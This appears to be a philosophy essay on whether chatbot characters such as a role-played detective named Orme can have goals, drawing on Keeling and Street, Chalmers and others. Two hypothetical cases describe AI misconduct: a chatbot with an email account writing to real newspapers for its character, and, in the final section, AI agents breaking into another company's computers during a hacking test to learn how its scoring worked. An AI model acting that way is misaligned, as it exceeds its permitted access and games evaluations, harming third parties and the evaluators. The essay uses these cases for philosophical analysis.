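
Birch allows that something mental might happen within a single step. But a desire for fame has to last longer than a moment, so if nothing persists from one reply to the next, nothing in the chat can want fame as Ada does.

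*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* replies that an online shopping cart also runs on machines around the world, and we still think the cart exists. This shows that one lasting thing can be spread over many machines. But a cart only has to keep a list, and Birch argues that a list of what everyone has said isn't enough for a mind.

In one of Birch's cases, one doctor takes over from another and has the clinical notes. The notes clearly don't make her the same doctor, or even a continuation of him. Keeling and Street answer that this is because the two doctors have different memories and dispositions. Two running copies of one model have the same dispositions, so when the second copy receives the record, it continues just as the first would have. They think that a sufficiently similar model could also take over, as in *The Princess Bride*, where one man after another becomes the Dread Pirate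 Roberts.

This reply is fairly convincing about goals. If the machine in Vancouver has had Orme phone the *Gazette* without success, and the machine in Virginia reads this and has him try the *Courier*, then the second step continues whatever the first was doing. This leaves open whether either step involves wanting anything.

### Two minds or four

Keeling and Street think that a chatbot's character can have goals, but they begin with characters that don't. Roberta and Callum are playing *Dungeons and Dragons*, a game in which people act out characters in a shared story. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who thinks things were better before bards came to court, and Callum plays Cadenza, a bard who follows her everywhere. Because Callum knows that the Queen wants order at court, he can predict that Roberta will snap at him if Cadenza interrupts the Queen, which he couldn't have worked out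 from Roberta's brain cells.

Interpretationists think that something has goals if attributing goals to it predicts and explains its behavior well. On this view, the Queen is beginning to look like something with goals. But Keeling and Street point out that we can explain the game by supposing that there are four minds, belonging to Roberta, Callum, the Queen and Cadenza, or by supposing that there are only two, belonging to Roberta and Callum, who each want to keep the game going and have beliefs about what the characters are like.

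They give several reasons for preferring the explanation with two minds. If both explanations predict equally well, we shouldn't add minds we don't need. The two-mind explanation also works when the players aren't playing, whereas the Queen's wishes don't help us predict what Roberta will order for dinner. Finally, it explains interruptions. Suppose Cadenza starts lecturing on the equations of fluid flow, and Roberta stops the game to ask Callum what he's doing. Roberta's desire for a good game easily explains why she stops, but nothing the Queen wants could.

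The same is true of Orme and his novelist. We can predict what Orme will do in chapter four from his desire for fame, but our prediction will be better if we also know that the novelist needs him in Lisbon by page 200.

If a chatbot's character is like the Queen, someone must be playing it, most obviously the user or the model. Birch's comparison with the triangles suggests that it's the user, who imagines a companion and attributes goals to it. Keeling and Street discuss the film *Cast Away*, in which Chuck, alone on an island, befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. The ball only moves when something pushes it, so attributing wishes to Wilson doesn't help predict anything. Keeling and Street imagine that Chuck's brother joins him, and that each man separately predicts Wilson's behavior from what he believes Wilson thinks and wants. We have no reason to expect their predictions to agree.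 But if two people disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request, they can make the request and find out who was right.

This is a good argument against the view that the character is just in the user's head, but it doesn't show that the character has goals. Two readers who disagree about whether Orme will get into the photograph can also check, by reading chapter four. In both cases something outside the person guessing determines the answer. For the novel it is the novelist, so it matters a lot whether anything has the same relation to a chatbot's character as she has to Orme.

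### Is anyone playing the Assistant?

People sometimes picture the model as a *shoggoth*, a shapeless alien that shows users a friendly human face. If this picture is right, the shoggoth plays the Assistant the way Roberta plays the Queen, and any real goals belong to the shoggoth.

Keeling and Street reject this partly because several models, or several copies of one, may contribute to a single character. They also appeal to the *persona selection model*, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah described in a February 2026 post published by the AI company Anthropic. Roughly, a model learns to play many characters by predicting human text, and further training then picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what the chatbot will do, we should therefore ask what the Assistant is like.

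Keeling and Street cite evidence from the post that, outside dialogues between a user and an assistant, fine-tuned models behave much like models that have only learned to predict text. For instance, they produce strings of computer-readable data, which make no sense as the behavior of something with beliefs and wishes. If a creature with its own plans were always at work behind the Assistant, we might have expected to see some sign of it in these cases.

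Keeling and Street call this evidence early. It is also limited because a goal needn't show itself in every situation. For example, nobody could learn that Ada wants fame by watching her do a crossword. But the evidence does make it less plausible that the model has a rich psychology independent of the characters it plays.

Goldstein and Lederman reach a similar conclusion about models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that they don't think we can adequately predict a model's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This is what we'd expect if the same model is a patient tutor in one conversation and a swindler in another. Their view leaves open whether attributing beliefs and desires to the model would let us predict what it does within a single conversation.

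Keeling and Street argue that neither the user nor the model plays the character, and they conclude that the character has beliefs and goals of its own. They think its mind exists in the conversation, as a pattern in what the character and the user say to each other, rather than inside the model. They claim only that this is plausible if interpretationism is true, and they take no position on whether the character experiences anything.

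Keeling and Street's argument works better for the Assistant than for Orme. Suppose the user types that she isn't playing any more and that her chest hurts. Most commercial chatbots would presumably drop Orme and tell her to call an ambulance. We can explain this by supposing that the Assistant was trying to give her an entertaining game and also cares, or behaves as if it cares, about her safety. Orme's desire for fame doesn't explain it. By Keeling and Street's own reasoning, we should then count the user and the Assistant but not Orme, who would be to the Assistant what the Queen is to Roberta.

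They allow for something like this. If a user types "You are a pirate", they doubt that the pirate has enough of a psychology to make it useful to talk about its beliefs and wishes. Training shapes the Assistant in much more detail. But if a user gets a chatbot to abandon the Assistant altogether, they think a new character may have replaced the old one. An Orme who kept talking about the *Gazette* even after she mentioned her chest would be a better candidate for having goals.

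If nothing is playing the Assistant, it may be misleading to call it a character. Ada's mother brought her up to be charming to journalists, but that doesn't mean someone else is playing Ada.

### A quasi-desire for fame

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers attributes *quasi-desires* to chatbots so that he can describe them without deciding whether their desires are real. Something has a quasi-desire for fame if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that desires fame. An interpretationist would say that this is all there is to desiring fame, but Chalmers leaves that open.

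It takes little to have a quasi-desire. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes Chalmers's example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which we can interpret as desiring to cover the whole apartment. So it seems clear that something in the chat quasi-desires fame, or at least quasi-desires to play a man who does, but it is harder to say what that something is.

Chalmers says he has had hundreds of emails from people who became convinced that a new being, whom he calls Aura, had emerged from their conversations with a chatbot and had projects of its own. If Aura exists, there are several things it could be:

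1. It could be the model. But a model is a set of numbers, which does nothing until a computer uses it.
2. It could be the computer. But one computer serves many users at once, and a conversation can move from one computer to another.
3. It could be the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever computers. Chalmers calls this a *virtual instance*. But a company can switch to another model halfway through, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
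4. It could be a *thread*, which is a series of steps in which each step receives the record of the conversation from the one before.

Chalmers prefers the thread. *Where is the Mind?* argues for the virtual instance instead, even in cases where the model changes. Suppose the company switches models after Orme's call to the *Gazette*. If Chalmers is right, the same thing goes on quasi-desiring fame, but on the other view the first quasi-desire has ended and a new individual continues its predecessor's project.

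A thread is also inactive most of the time. When the user goes to bed, no computer is working on her conversation, but if she types something the next morning, the chatbot will go on as Orme. Overnight, the thread is like Ada in dreamless sleep, who would look for her good coat if someone woke her. If the user never comes back, the thread is more like Ada in a coma from which nobody will ever wake her. If the company deletes the record, nothing is left that could continue as Orme.

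Congdon makes two objections to the whole approach. The first is that quasi-desires are too easy to have, because even ELIZA had a quasi-desire to learn about its users, and there seems to be a difference in kind between ELIZA and a modern chatbot. Chalmers's definition doesn't capture this difference, but we can still ask how much attributing a quasi-desire helps us predict. For ELIZA, we can predict almost nothing except that it will ask another question.

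The second objection is that one instruction can turn the character into a villain who wants the opposite of what it wanted a minute ago. Congdon concludes that when we say what the character wants, we are making a prediction about a particular context, not describing a psychological state. Ada, by contrast, wouldn't stop wanting fame because someone typed a new description of her. This difference is a good reason to be careful about saying what a chatbot wants in general. But something in the conversation could still have a goal while the instructions stay the same, since a goal that is easy to change may guide what happens until someone changes it.

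### The people who made it

Another possibility is that the goals belong to human beings. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* discusses a program that monitors people's mental health and suggests helplines when it detects warning signs. Popa allows that the program behaves as if it had a goal, and that this may be enough for a minimal kind of agency. But the goal of getting people help belongs to those who designed and approved the program. The program might set itself sub-goals, such as finding out how someone has been sleeping, but only as a means to what its designers wanted.

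Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility. If the program wrongly classifies a patient as recovered and she gets worse, we should ask what the designers overlooked and why a doctor thought the program was suitable for her, rather than blame only the program.

This is sensible, but people can be responsible for what something does even if it has goals of its own. Someone who trains a dog to attack visitors is to blame when it bites them, even though the dog is trying to bite them. Popa contrasts AI programs with animals, to which we can attribute goals such as survival. But animals don't choose their goals either, and the goals are still their own.

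The people involved may also lack the character's goal. The user who asked for Orme wants to be entertained, and the company wants her to renew her subscription. Neither wants a detective called Orme to become famous, and both might be horrified if the chatbot got access to an email account and wrote to a real newspaper about him. Popa's view works best for programs that do what their designers hoped.

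### Offering Orme the money

The novel leaves open whether Orme would take a bribe to stay out of the papers, and nobody can offer him one there. But the user can make him an offer in the chat. Suppose she offers him ten thousand pounds and he turns it down.

She may have discovered something about him, or she may only have caused the program to write a sequel. She can find out more by regenerating the answer many times, which Shanahan and colleagues suggest as a way to tell whether a chatbot is making things up, since made-up answers will vary a lot. If Orme refuses the money in 96 replies out of 100, the system was already disposed to have him refuse before anyone asked. If he refuses in 52, there was no preference to discover, just as there is no object to discover when a chatbot plays twenty questions without fixing one at the start.

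So a chatbot's character, unlike the Orme of the novel, can have stable preferences that nobody wrote down. Having a goal requires some dispositions, but stable preferences aren't enough. If a hundred fans of the novel guessed what Orme would do, 96 might say that he'd refuse, but their agreement wouldn't mean that anyone was turning down money.

The chat also differs from the novel when the character contradicts himself. If the novelist writes in one chapter that Orme has always wanted fame, and in another that he never has, there may be no fact about which is right. With the chatbot, we can look at what it does next. If it says as Orme that he no longer cares about publicity, and then steers every scene towards a reporter, we have some reason to think the statement was wrong, as we would with Ada.

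No one chose the chatbot's sentences one by one, so we can't explain them by a novelist's plans. Something in the system presumably represents Orme as a man who wants fame, and this helps to produce the words. But the novelist's idea of Orme also helped to produce her words, and that idea didn't have fame as a goal. In the chat, the system only has to represent phone calls that would make Orme famous *in the story*, which it can do without being set to make anybody famous.

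Now suppose the user gives the chatbot an email account and tells it to keep playing Orme and do whatever he would do. It writes to the actual *Gazette*. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) discusses an assistant that can plan, send real emails and buy real things. He says that when it comes to the assistant's goals and intentions, "there is little to distinguish role play from authenticity". He still thinks it has no needs or desires of its own, not even a desire to help.

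The email being real doesn't show that the goal is real, because plenty of things have real effects without having goals. A program that sends out a newsletter every Monday sends real emails, and a novel containing a working recipe for poison could get someone killed. As Shanahan and colleagues say, someone tricked into sending real money won't be much comforted to learn that the chatbot was only playing a role. That is a reason to take the consequences seriously, and it would be just as good a reason if nothing in the system had goals.

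Why the system sends one email and not another matters more. Suppose the *Gazette* doesn't answer, so the system writes to the *Courier*. It reads that the *Courier*'s crime editor is on leave and writes to her deputy instead. It had planned to try the *Herald* next, but learns that the paper has closed and drops the idea without first trying and failing. The system now does some things because it expects them to lead to press coverage, and stops when it no longer expects that. Similar behavior justified describing Adams and Dickinson's rats as pressing a lever *for* pellets. If having a goal requires only this modest kind of means-end reasoning, the system has one.

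A chatbot without an email account, which could only talk, might still try to persuade the user to write to the *Gazette* for it, and change its argument when she objected. We'd have the same reason to attribute a goal to it, even if she ignored everything it said.

A system that is only playing Orme may still want press coverage. An undercover officer who plays a drug buyer really does try to buy the drugs, though for her own reasons. When playing a part involves actually getting something done, the player can have the character's goal as a means to her own. Roberta can play the Queen without keeping order at a real court, but a chatbot that plays Orme with an email account may need to get his name into a real newspaper.

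The goal still wouldn't belong to a detective with a scrapbook, because no such man exists. If anything has the goal, it is the system running in that conversation, which fits only part of Orme's description. Keeling and Street would call this system the character and Chalmers would call it a thread, but they largely agree about which events it consists of.

Whether real chatbots work like this is partly an empirical question. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models represent the world. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. Researchers trained a second program to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and it got only 1.7% of squares wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether chatbots have desires. They think the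 answer depends on whether a chatbot's output is stable enough that we can best explain it as promoting goals, and they find the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive. A system that works for hours on a program, runs tests and changes its approach when they fail should provide better evidence than a chat about a body in an alley.

### Motives in an incident report

People who investigate what AI systems have done often can't wait for philosophers to settle this question. Suppose some AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks on their own, break into another company's computers during a test of their hacking skills. An investigator reads their messages and reports that they seem to have wanted mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

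This is an ordinary claim about a motive, and we can check its consequences. If the agents were after the scoring program, they should have kept looking for it even when they could have copied the answers, and moving the answers elsewhere wouldn't have kept them out. If they wanted the answers, they should have lost interest once they had them. The investigator can compare the agents' messages and actions with both predictions without knowing whether the agents' goals are real or only quasi-goals, or whether they belong to characters, threads or something else.

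She may need to know more to say that the agents deserve blame or that stopping them was bad for them. Her finding about the motive doesn't depend on either claim.

The claim that the agents were only playing hackers is a testable explanation of where their behavior came from, not a reason to dismiss her finding. If the agents went after the scoring program because their instructions cast them as hackers, they should leave it alone when told to play accountants. If they acquired an interest in scoring programs during training, they will probably go looking for it as accountants too.
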